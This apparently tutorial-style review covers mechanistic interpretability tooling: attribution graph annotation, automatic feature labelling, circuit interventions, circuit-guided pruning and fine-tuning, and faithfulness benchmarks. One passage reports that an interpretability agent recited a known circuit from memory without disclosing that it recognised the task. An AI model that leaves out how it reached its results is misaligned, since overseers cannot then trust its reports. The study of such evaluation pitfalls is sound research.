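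Hanna and colleagues' circuit has 26 pinned nodes: the output, three prompt tokens and 22 features. They put 19 of the features into supernodes.

| Supernode | Features | Token where they are active |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

Grouping nodes takes judgement. Each node is a feature at one token, and one of the Texas features appears twice in this circuit, at "Dallas" and at "is". The annotator put the "Dallas" node in the Texas supernode and left the "is" node ungrouped. Another annotator might reasonably have put both in the same group.

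### Saving, sharing and importing graphs

The viewer stores the circuit in the page's web address. For example, the node `20_15589_9` is feature 15589 in layer 20 at token 9, "Dallas". The address also contains the supernodes, their names and the pruning threshold, which is 0.6 for this circuit instead of the default 0.8. Anyone who opens the link sees the same circuit beside the fuller graph, and a script can read the node numbers from the address to change those features.

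Neuronpedia also accepts graphs from other tools, as long as the files follow its public JSON schemas. One schema covers the graph and another the details of each feature, and both are based on Anthropic's original format. Users paste a file into a validator, which lists errors, missing fields and optional fields they could add. An uploaded graph supports the same pinning, grouping and sharing as one made on the site. Neuronpedia's early examples include a GPT-2 small graph from Goodfire and a graph of a four-layer model from EleutherAI.

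### Automatic labels and their accuracy

Reading the top texts for hundreds of features would take too long, so when the user hovers over a node, Neuronpedia shows a label that a language model wrote in advance.

Neuronpedia's older method for labelling features gave a language model texts and the feature's activation on each token. A method introduced in June 2025 also gives the model the output tokens the feature promotes and the tokens that immediately follow its strongest activations. For one feature, the older method produced a label that mixed locations, political words and code, while the new method produced "cities". For another, every following token was "8", so the new method produced the label "say 8", even though the promoted tokens were unrelated to that number.

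Neuronpedia first ran the new method on layers 16 to 25 of the Gemma 2 2B transcoders. It expected the method to do worse on subtle patterns across long texts, but had not found an example. The announcement gives no accuracy score.

Patel and colleagues tested similar labels, which GPT-5 mini wrote from five top-activating texts and the tokens each feature promotes and suppresses. A language model shown the evidence for a feature and ten descriptions picked the right description 79.9% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When shown a description and ten texts, five of which had activated the feature, it picked the right texts 85.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These scores are good, but in a circuit with 50 labelled features, about ten labels could still fail the first test.

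Both tests also rely on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, but the feature may be only weakly active on the prompt in the graph. Birardi and Paulo (2025) give an example in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. On the Dallas prompt, one feature has an activation of 3.6 on the word "is", so it looks like a detector for that word. On related prompts it also fires on "the" and "as", reaching 62.9. "Capital" comes next at each of these positions, so the better label is "say capital". Someone who saw the label "is" would probably dismiss the feature as grammar and leave it out of the circuit.

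A label can also describe the top texts correctly but be wrong for the prompt. Patel and colleagues' labels for the Dallas graph include "capital (economics)", because that feature's top texts are about loans and capital markets. A reader might conclude that the model was processing the prompt as being about finance, when the feature may just respond to the word "capital".

Top texts and promoted tokens also mostly show what happens right where a unit fires, a weakness that *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls locality bias. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained an MLP neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Effects can be distant too. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position in the text. A unit that responds to something at the start of a long prompt, or affects the output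 much later, is therefore easy to mislabel.

### Views for other kinds of unit

The attribution graph viewer treats a feature at one token as the basic unit. Other interfaces display whole components, attention heads or individual weights.

#### CircuitKIT's component graphs

CircuitKIT draws a circuit as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. A node's colour shows its type and its size shows its score, and darker edges have higher scores. The output is a single HTML file, so the recipient doesn't need to install anything, and it includes a slider for hiding weaker edges. CircuitKIT also has an editor for adding and removing nodes.

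Its comparison mode places circuits from different methods, tasks or random seeds side by side and shows how well their scores correlate. Seth and colleagues compared the 15 top-scoring nodes from six search methods on the IOI task. Of the 15 heads they took from the published circuit, EAP-GP's top nodes included ten and IBCircuit's included five. Component graphs are quick to read, but they don't show what a head does.

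#### HeadVis for attention heads

Anthropic built HeadVis to show what an attention head does across ordinary text. In a typical session described in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), the user starts with a scatter plot of all the heads and picks one with an extreme value on some measure, such as how often it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. The tool then shows the texts on which that head is most active. Hovering over a token shows where the head attends from that position, and query-key attribution lists the pairs of features responsible for that attention.

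The HeadVis case studies, on heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku, show that a label based on a single task can miss other things a head does. Earlier work had identified one head as measuring the width of a line of text. In HeadVis, the same head also links the two parts of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776, and connects the pieces of long words. Even that description was incomplete, because among years the head attends strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986, a limit that would be hard to guess from the examples.

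Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues now think it finds whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. The role names in the IOI circuit also come from narrow templates, so "name mover" may describe only part of what those heads do.

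Examples alone don't always explain what an attention head does. Researchers could make little sense of how one head attended between places until they typed in their own sentences. They wrote 185 of the form "(five cities) are all cities in (country)", with one city in the wrong country. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the wrong city more than to any other city.

Anthropic's *headvis* repository doesn't include that text box or the function for ranking all heads by how strongly they connect two chosen tokens. It consists of the interface and a specification, so users have to write the code that runs their model. Anthropic released it as a reference version and does not maintain it. Most people will find it easier to use Neuronpedia, which hosts pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). Each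 head has its own link, and users can download the underlying data.

#### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer

OpenAI trained a transformer on Python code with most of the model's weights set to zero, so each unit has few connections. Neuronpedia's viewer for this model puts one MLP neuron in the middle. Vertical lines represent the residual stream dimensions that the neuron reads from and writes to, and other neurons that use the same dimensions appear at the sides.

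The standard labelling method gave Lin and colleagues useless labels like "snippets of code", so they wrote a method for Python that produces labels such as "for loop and its iterable". Negative activations also carry meaning in this model, so the viewer labels positive and negative activations separately. For example, one neuron's strongest positive activations are on the keyword `for`, and its strongest negative ones are on the function `sorted`. The viewer covers only MLP neurons so far, and Lin and colleagues advise caution because they have not fully validated it.

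A related site, Weightpedia, has an unusually strict standard for explanations of the same model's weights. The goal is to write a short Python function or search pattern that correctly predicts when a given weight matters, and most labels are too vague to be tested this way.

### Grouping features automatically

Annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues, so a thousand graphs would take a researcher most of a year. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues called annotation and grouping "highly manual" and listed automating them as an open problem, which several groups have since tried to solve.

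#### Asking a language model

Patel and colleagues give a language model the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and ask it to group and name them. The model then assigns the remaining features to groups in batches of 50, and a final pass merges similar groups and removes irrelevant ones. The whole process costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features.

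The results were compared with 15 human-annotated graphs. A language model read a description of each group of features and had to pick out the group's one member from ten features. It then had to pick out the five texts, from a set of ten, that activated the group's members.

| Groups made by | Right feature | Right texts | Features grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| Pipeline, 50 top features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
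| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random choice | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The first column probably overstates the pipeline's performance, because the pipeline forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. On actual texts, the pipeline and the human annotators did about equally well. Neither test measures whether the pipeline and the annotators grouped the same features together, or whether the groups match how the model works.

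The pipeline found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. It also ignores each feature's layer and token, as well as the edges between features, which human annotators use constantly.

Annotation at scale is perhaps most useful for deciding which graphs to read. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had another language model rate how interesting they were, and looked at the top ten. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the model continued the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph contained several groups of river features although the prompt never mentions water, which suggests that the model was already preparing to name a river.

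#### Grouping by effect or by fixed rules

ADAG avoids locality bias by describing each neuron with two lists of numbers: how much each prompt token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. It then groups neurons that are similar on both lists. This almost never combines neurons with opposite effects on the output, whereas simpler clustering methods did so in 10% to 23% of pairs. The user has to choose the number of groups.

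A language model then describes each group, and ADAG tests the description by using it to predict the group's numbers. For eight groups from the capitals task, human and automatic descriptions predicted inputs about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. The automatic descriptions predicted outputs better, at 0.81 against 0.65. ADAG writes several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. Its description still did much worse than the human one on the inputs to the "say Austin" group (0.44 against 0.67).

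Birardi and Paulo group features with fixed rules instead of a language model. Their software runs each feature on four or five related prompts, records where it is most active, and uses those measurements to assign it a role and a name. A reader who disagrees with an assignment can trace it to the threshold that produced it, which isn't possible when a language model does the grouping.

On the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 features into eight supernodes. The resulting circuit had a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a human-made version, but it contained about twenty times as many features. Birardi and Paulo also used the groups to redirect answers about the 49 other states to "Austin". The automatic groups worked for 40 states and the human-made ones for 38, a difference too small to mean much.

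#### Letting an agent run the experiments

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave Claude Opus 4.1 the tools a researcher would use, including activation patching and attention patterns. Claude studied one component at a time, proposing hypotheses and writing new prompts to test them, and then grouped the components by role. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component.

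For six tasks with published circuits, the agent's conclusions often agreed with the experts' but usually didn't match them completely. Overall, the agent did no better than a single request that gave the same model a fixed set of results.

Agreement with published work was a poor test. Claude could recite much of the IOI circuit from memory, including head numbers and roles, yet it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. When Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results, Claude's accuracy barely fell until noise made up more than 70% of them. Claude may have recovered the pattern despite the noise, or may have relied partly on memory.

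Some of the published labels were doubtful too. Other researchers had labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but across 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need expert labels. They swap the weights of two heads, which should hardly change the output if the heads do the same job. A clustering score based on these swaps ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that heads in the same group are more interchangeable. On IOI, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28, so the agent was finding real structure. The experts' groups beat the agent's average on all five tasks tested.

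### Analysis without labels

Circuit-motifs, a tool by Michael Kenney, loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format and, without labelling anything, searches it for small wiring patterns that recur. This method, called motif analysis, comes from systems biology. A typical motif has three nodes, in which A feeds B and both feed C.

Mislabelled features can't affect the result, and the method could compare graphs for unrelated prompts even when the graphs share no features. But it can't show what a circuit is about, and the result still depends on the pruning threshold because removing an edge can destroy a motif.

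### Checking someone else's circuit

In the Dallas circuit, "Dallas" leads to Texas, and Texas plus "capital" leads to Austin. The human-made version that Birardi and Paulo measured has a replacement score of only 0.30, but the diagram doesn't show how much it leaves out.

Annotators can easily produce this kind of neatness without meaning to. Someone who expects a Texas step will look for Texas features, pin them and move on, and pruning may already have removed whatever didn't fit. Automation can have the same bias. Patel and colleagues instruct a language model to produce "a cohesive attribution graph that highlights the main intent" of the prompt and to discard groups with no clear connection to the reasoning or the answer. Those rules make graphs easier to read but could also remove evidence that the model being studied did something unexpected.

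A second person can use a shared link to check the annotations. They can raise the pruning threshold and see whether any large new inputs appear. They can click each supernode's members and read the texts before looking at the names, or look for strong inputs to each node that the annotator didn't pin, especially error nodes and features that suppress the answer. They can also ungroup everything and sort the features themselves. If they end up with different groups, that is a reason to trust the original names less.

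The link doesn't record how many other prompts the annotator tried before finding one with a clear graph, so it is worth asking.

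## Testing circuits by intervening on the model

An attribution graph holds attention patterns, normalisation and error nodes fixed, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a feature in that model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Activation patching applies much the same test to whole components.

Testing a circuit requires intervening on the model, because activations can contain information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen asked several models to continue a story by introducing an animal. In some models, a small classifier could predict the animal fairly well from the activations at the end of the prompt. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced those activations, at every layer, with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal less than 10% of the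 time and usually kept the original one.

### Changing a feature with circuit-tracer

An intervention in circuit-tracer consists of a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new activation. The code below uses the Gemma 2 2B replacement model loaded earlier. It changes the activation of one of the Texas features, number 15589 in layer 20, at the token "Dallas".

```python
prompt = "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is"
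_, activations = model.get_activations(prompt)

texas = (20, 9, 15589)      # layer, position, feature
new_logits, new_activations = model.feature_intervention(
    prompt, [(*texas, -4 * activations[texas])])
```

The last call returns both the new logits and the new activations, so the user can also check the features that the graph places downstream. The list can contain many interventions, and the prompt doesn't need its own graph. The library can keep applying a change while the model generates longer text. Neuronpedia offers feature interventions in the browser.

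The model's own MLP blocks keep running during an intervention. If z holds a transcoder's original feature activations and z′ the edited ones, the edit adds

Δ = W_dec (z′ − z)

to the output of the corresponding MLP block. Suppose a feature has activation 2 and decoder vector (0, 1). Setting it to zero changes the activation by −2 and adds (0, −2) to the block's output. Multiplying it by −4 changes the activation from 2 to −8 and adds (0, −10), five times as much.

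### What the three modes hold fixed

Hanna and colleagues built three intervention modes into the library. They differ in how much of the model can respond to the change.

| Mode | What it holds fixed | What can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative (the default) | Only the features the user sets | All later features |
| Constrained | MLP outputs within a chosen range of layers, apart from the user's change | Everything after that range |
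| Direct-effects | All other features | The output, through direct paths only |

Suppose feature A in layer 3 adds 1 to the logit for "Austin" and also activates feature B in layer 5, which adds 2. If the user sets A to zero, B also turns off under iterative patching, and the logit falls by 3. Direct-effects patching keeps B active, so the logit falls by 1. Under constrained patching, the logit falls by 3 if the range ends at layer 4, because B can still change, and by 1 if the range ends at layer 6, because B's contribution stays fixed.

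Constrained patching is mainly useful with cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to many layers. A later layer's output may partly be a response to an earlier layer's output, so adding a feature's change at every layer while those layers also respond could count the same effect twice. Constrained patching avoids this by computing all the changed MLP outputs in advance. Iterative patching includes every knock-on effect, so it tests a particular edge less precisely.

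The experiments that introduced constrained patching also kept attention patterns fixed, so they can't show whether a feature affects where heads attend. Fixing attention makes part of the test too easy to pass. If the graph contains the path A → B → C → "Austin", suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, because the edge from A to B was computed from the same weights that determine this effect. The informative part of the test is whether C and "Austin" weaken too.

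### Replacing Texas with California

Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching to test the Texas step in the Dallas circuit. They traced a similar prompt about Oakland to find features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. The original value presumably comes from the Oakland prompt, since multiplying a feature that was inactive on the Dallas prompt would leave it at zero. They applied the changes in layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the chosen features to have an effect.

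| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | 0.036 or less | 0.303 |
| San | 0.036 or less | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |

The published chart gives a reworded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which matters for reproducing these probabilities.

The result supports the proposed circuit because it is so specific. Random damage would be unlikely to make the model name the right capital of the right state. The model also named Sacramento rather than a better-known Californian city, which suggests that the part of the circuit that makes it name a capital was still working. But the experiment used only one prompt and one pair of very strong changes. It shows that the model can use these features to choose a capital, and is weaker evidence that it normally relies on them.

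### Turning off Spanish

The other example tests whether Gemma 2 2B represents the language of an answer separately from its content. The prompt is "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which the model normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". Hanna and colleagues' graph has separate groups of features for basketball and for Spanish. The Spanish group contains 13 features in layers 17 to 25.

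They suppressed the Spanish features at every token except the marker that opens the text, and kept doing so as the model generated new tokens. The model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". It switched to English but kept to the subject of basketball, as the graph predicts. ("Basket" is also informal Spanish for the sport, so the clear switch comes one word later.)

Hanna and colleagues set the features to −2 times their original values, though they describe this as turning the features off. Setting them to zero would have been a smaller change, and the published example doesn't show whether it would have been enough.

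### Why a changed answer may not confirm the circuit

Transcoder feature activations are never negative, so no text can produce a value of −4 times the original. In the Dallas example, the first fifth of the change to each Texas feature removes the feature, and the rest pushes the model in the opposite direction. Activations like these may never have occurred in the model before, so its response may be weak evidence of how it processes ordinary prompts.

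A large change can also affect unrelated parts of the model through normalisation. If the residual stream has length 10 and an intervention adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the new length is about 14. The next normalisation step then shrinks the stream's original contents by about 30%, and that alone could change the model's answer.

A strongly amplified feature might also promote the new answer directly, without the proposed intermediate steps. For example, features for California may slightly raise the logit for "Sacramento" whether or not the model retrieves the state's capital. If those features are amplified to ten times their usual activation, this effect could become large enough to change the answer.

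Setting the known features to zero could fail to change the answer even if the circuit is correct. Information about Texas may remain in the reconstruction error or in features that the researcher missed, and constrained patching leaves out some of a feature's effects. A strong intervention is a reasonable way to compensate, but it needs controls.

### Controls that make the test stronger

The simplest control is to apply the same intervention to random features that were active on the same prompt. Ideally, the random changes are as large as the real one, measured by the length of the vector they add. Matching only the number of features isn't quite enough, because multiplying a strong feature by five changes the model much more than doing the same to a weak one.

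As another check, the researcher might plot a dose curve, which shows the probability of "Austin" when the Texas features are multiplied by 0.5, 0, −1, −2 and −4. If the probability falls steadily, starting between 1 and 0, that would suggest the model relies on these features at their normal strength. If the probability doesn't change until −4, it is harder to rule out that the intervention disrupted the model more generally.

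The strength and layer range of an intervention also need testing on new prompts, because a researcher who tries enough settings can probably find one that produces the desired answer on a single prompt. Birardi and Paulo's attempt to redirect 49 states to "Austin", described in the previous section, is more convincing in this respect than a single successful example.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses several of these controls to study activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. The study compares each steering direction with random directions of the same length. In one experiment, it also reverses every direction while keeping the same attention heads and strength, and it uses validation data to choose the layers, heads and strength before the main evaluation. Researchers could also use all of these controls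 with transcoder features.

### A circuit study with controls

Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer to study whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. One of their prompts is "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" follows. In the tool's graphs, features for the planned word activated features that promote the right article.

They tested this on a dataset of 458 descriptions, 105 of which call for "an". A program selected the planning features by fixed rules, so nobody had to pick them by hand for each prompt. They set the features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

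Zeroing the features made the models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them made the models much better at it. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", the more common article, which the models probably choose by default. As a control, the researchers changed an equal number of random features active at the same token. Performance occasionally fell when these were zeroed, but it didn't improve when they were amplified.

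The effect of setting features to zero is probably the best evidence here, because zero is a normal value for a feature. The control changes the same number of features but not by the same amount, so the comparison is less strict than it could be.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly. With direct-effects patching, zeroing the features did less harm, and amplifying them hurt about as often as it helped. Much of the original effect therefore seems to pass through other features, as the graphs suggest.

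Another of their experiments shows that an intervention can work without confirming the full explanation. They asked the models to complete rhyming couplets, suppressing the features for the original rhyme (using a factor of −3) and amplifying those for a new one (using a factor of 7). They chose both factors by manual search. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% of the time that they normally rhyme correctly.

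If the models were planning the whole line, the earlier words should also have changed to suit the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often from either line. The features clearly affected the last word, but there was little sign that the models had fitted the rest of the line to it.

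### Pruning a model with a circuit

The interventions described so far last for one run. CircuitKIT can also use a circuit to change a model permanently, for example to make it smaller. These changes use scores for components or neurons rather than for transcoder features. They test whether the units a method ranks highly are the ones a model needs for a task.

Pruning removes the units with the lowest scores. In CircuitKIT, it takes a few lines:

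```python
import circuitkit as ck

pipe = ck.Pipeline("meta-llama/Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct", task="boolq")
pipe.discover(algorithm="ibcircuit", level="neuron")
pipe.prune(sparsity=0.3)
pipe.export("./pruned")
ck.benchmark("./pruned", tasks=["boolq"])
```

The `prune` step only sets the selected units to zero, so the model stays the same size until `export` removes them.

Seth and colleagues tested pruning on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed 30% of the attention heads and MLP blocks, choosing them by circuit scores, by standard pruning scores or at random. The original model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. The table also shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The original model's perplexity was 11.

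| Selection method | Share of accuracy kept | Resulting accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor (standard) | 102.7% | 78% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 74% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 70% | 56 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 65% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 43% | 36 |
| Random | 51.9% | 39% | About 340,000 |
| CD-T | 50.2% | 38% | 1,407 |
| Weight magnitude (standard) | 50.1% | 38% | 3,335 |
| Wanda (standard) | 50.1% | 38% | About 13,000 |

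Reporting the percentage of accuracy kept makes the weaker results look better than they are. Guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the model pruned with EAP-IG did worse than chance. The lowest score, 38%, is about what a model would get by always answering "no", because roughly 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes".

IBCircuit came close to Taylor, a standard method that uses gradients to estimate how much removing a unit would increase the model's loss. IBCircuit may have done well because it learns its scores by running the model with units masked, which is similar to pruning. But even the best pruned models became much worse at predicting ordinary text. EAP-IG had the lowest perplexity but still failed at the task, so neither task performance nor perplexity is enough by itself.

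#### Faithful circuits that pruned badly

Seth and colleagues found that more faithful circuits tended to be worse guides to pruning. Across ten selection methods, the correlation between patching faithfulness and the share of accuracy kept was −0.78. Faithfulness here measures how well the behaviour survives when units outside the circuit receive activations from the corrupted prompt.

One reason may be that patching preserves any computation a unit performs on both prompts, while pruning removes it. A unit can therefore look unimportant under patching even though the model can't function without it.

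High faithfulness scores may also have been too easy to achieve. Each selection keeps 70% of the units, and even weight magnitude, which ignores the task, scored well on faithfulness. Its high faithfulness and poor pruning result contribute to the negative correlation. That correlation, −0.78, comes from one model and one task, and in Seth and colleagues' wider set of experiments, the correlation changes sign between tasks. The result is good evidence that faithfulness can't replace testing the pruned model, but not that faithful circuits are generally worse for pruning.

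### Quantisation

Quantisation saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. CircuitKIT can use a circuit to choose which components keep their original precision. In two models, Seth and colleagues stored most weights in 3 bits, kept 5% at full precision, and compared nine ways of choosing that 5%.

Patching faithfulness did not significantly predict how much accuracy the models kept after quantisation (a correlation of 0.23). Ablation faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit works when everything outside it is removed, predicted it better (0.73). Seth and colleagues suggest this is because removing units resembles quantisation errors more closely than swapping activations does.

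That explanation is plausible, but with only nine methods, a correlation of this size is uncertain. If the explanation is right, ablation faithfulness should also predict pruning results, because pruning removes units too. The paper doesn't report that correlation. Choosing components by circuit score was not significantly worse than treating all components alike, but that result gives little reason to do the extra work of scoring them.

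### Fine-tuning only the circuit

In the fine-tuning experiment, Seth and colleagues trained only the 30% of components with the highest scores and froze the rest. For comparison, they trained a random 30% and, separately, the whole model. They trained each version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three passes through the same 500 BoolQ questions, then tested it on 300 new ones.

| Selection method | Selected 30% | Random 30% | Whole model |
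|---|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 69.7% | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| EAP-IG | 67.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| EAP | 65.3% | 65.7% | 68.3% |
| Taylor | 69.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

IBCircuit beat random selection by three percentage points, or nine questions. Over all 16 combinations of method and model, the average difference between selected and random components was −0.1 points, so using circuits to select components made no measurable difference.

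The model scored 41.3% before training in this experiment, compared with 75.5% in the pruning experiment, because the two used different evaluation procedures. Some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected format. If so, training almost any set of weights could probably teach the model that format, and the experiment would be a weak test of whether the circuit matters.

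Freezing most of the model helped preserve its general abilities. Perplexity stayed between 11.6 and 14.1 when only 30% of the components could change, whether or not they were chosen at random. Training the whole model raised it to between 14.2 and 22.0. A user who wants to limit side effects can therefore freeze a random 70% of the components and skip the circuit search.

### Why the three changes gave different results

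Seth and colleagues attribute the results to what happens when a method misranks a component. Pruning removes the component completely, so good rankings matter a great deal. Quantisation only makes it less precise, so a mistake does less damage. In fine-tuning, the component still works but can't learn, and other components can usually learn the task instead.

This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them. A direct test would damage the same components to different degrees, for example by scaling their outputs to 75%, 50%, 25% and then zero. If the explanation is right, the choice of method should matter more as the damage increases.

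The results also need repeating, because nearly all of these experiments used a single random seed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that EAP-IG can find a different circuit when researchers use a new batch of examples from the same dataset or rephrase the prompts. With another sample, EAP-IG might therefore have removed different components, and the share of accuracy it kept might have been higher or lower than 57.1%. The large gap between EAP-IG and IBCircuit may well persist, but methods with similar scores could easily change order.

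CircuitKIT has an optional test for this, which repeats the search with different seeds and measures how much the intervention's effect varies. Seth and colleagues have not yet reported its results for pruning, quantisation or fine-tuning. Until they do, anyone planning to use a pruned model should repeat the search several times and benchmark each version on the tasks it will perform.

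## Faithfulness scores and benchmark results

The interventions in the previous section test one circuit at a time. To compare circuits, or the methods that find them, researchers usually use a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the model's behaviour remains after they ablate or patch everything outside the circuit.

### Normalised faithfulness

Most benchmarks use this version:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

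Here m is usually the average logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every unit ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the empty circuit has −1, a circuit with a logit difference of 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

Without the baseline, the same circuit would score 2/3, or 0.67. Wang and colleagues' 87% for the IOI circuit is also a ratio without a baseline, so it isn't directly comparable with normalised scores.

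Faithfulness can exceed 1. If a circuit leaves out the negative name movers, its logit difference might rise to 4, for a score of 1.25. Such a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, so it is a worse description of the model. Averages can also hide failures, because a circuit that scores 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half has a perfect average of 1.

### Completeness and minimality

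The whole model is perfectly faithful to itself, so faithfulness alone can't identify a good circuit. Wang and colleagues used two further criteria in the IOI study. Let F(X) be the average logit difference when only the units in X are working.

A circuit is complete if it responds to damage as the full model does. For every subset K of the circuit, this difference should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

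Suppose a circuit includes a name mover head that adds 2 to the logit difference but omits the backup heads, which add 1.4 when the name mover is removed. The circuit is faithful because it and the model both have a logit difference of 2. But removing the name mover from both leaves the circuit at 0 and the model at 1.4, so the circuit is incomplete.

A circuit is minimal if every unit in it matters. For each unit v, there should be some subset K for which this difference is large:

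|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

The subset K is needed because of units like the backup heads. Removing these heads from an intact circuit changes nothing, but removing them after the name mover has been removed lowers the logit difference by 1.4.

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, which form about 67 million subsets, too many to check them all. The circuit did well when the researchers removed whole classes of heads or random subsets, but badly when they removed subsets that a search algorithm had picked to expose gaps in the circuit.

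Faithfulness also doesn't show whether the intact model depends on the circuit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) therefore measure necessity by patching the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. They then subtract the average damage the same patch does to other tasks to get a task-specificity score. If patching a circuit removes 80% of the IOI behaviour and an average of 30% of the behaviour on other tasks, the score is 0.5.

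On Qwen3-1.7B, the top attention heads found by EAP-IG were about as necessary as any other method's on four of five tasks, but their specificity scores were negative on three tasks. EAP-IG picked many of the same heads for different tasks, so those heads probably perform general functions used on most prompts.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that a circuit's faithfulness depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

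For example, suppose one unit outputs 5 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, and later units depend on that constant. Circuit A leaves this unit out, while circuit B includes it but leaves out a head that accounts for a fifth of the behaviour.

| Replacement for everything outside the circuit | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the corrupted prompt | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Zero | 0.2 | 0.8 |

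Circuit A loses no performance under patching, which leaves the constant at 5, but its performance collapses under zero ablation, which removes the constant. Both scores are correct because patching tests whether the circuit contains what distinguishes the two prompts, while zero ablation tests whether the circuit can work almost alone.

In an extreme example from CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answer "No" to harmful requests. Under patching, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the score fell to −2.61, and the remaining model leaned towards "Yes" even more than the full model does on harmless requests. A tool that reported negative scores as zero would have hidden this reversal.

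Researchers also have to decide which edges count as part of the circuit. They can keep only the edges that a search selects, or every edge that leaves a selected node. Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every such edge. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the ablation, the rule for edges and the size of the circuit.

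### MIB

The main benchmark for comparing search methods is MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It fixes the prompts, their corrupted versions and the scoring, so that results from different groups are comparable. One of its two tracks covers circuits, and the other tests whether directions in a model's activations match chosen concepts.

The circuit track has four tasks:

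- IOI
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt
- ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge part

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every model is used for every task; GPT-2 small, for instance, is used only for IOI because it answers 6% of the colour questions correctly. Researchers develop methods on public data and upload circuits for scoring on a private test set. The colour task has only 50 private test questions, so small differences in its scores are unreliable.

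#### CPR and CMD

MIB scores a whole ranking of edges instead of one circuit. It takes the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of edges, measures the faithfulness of each circuit, and draws a curve. If k is the share of edges kept, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding units that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including units that push against the right answer.

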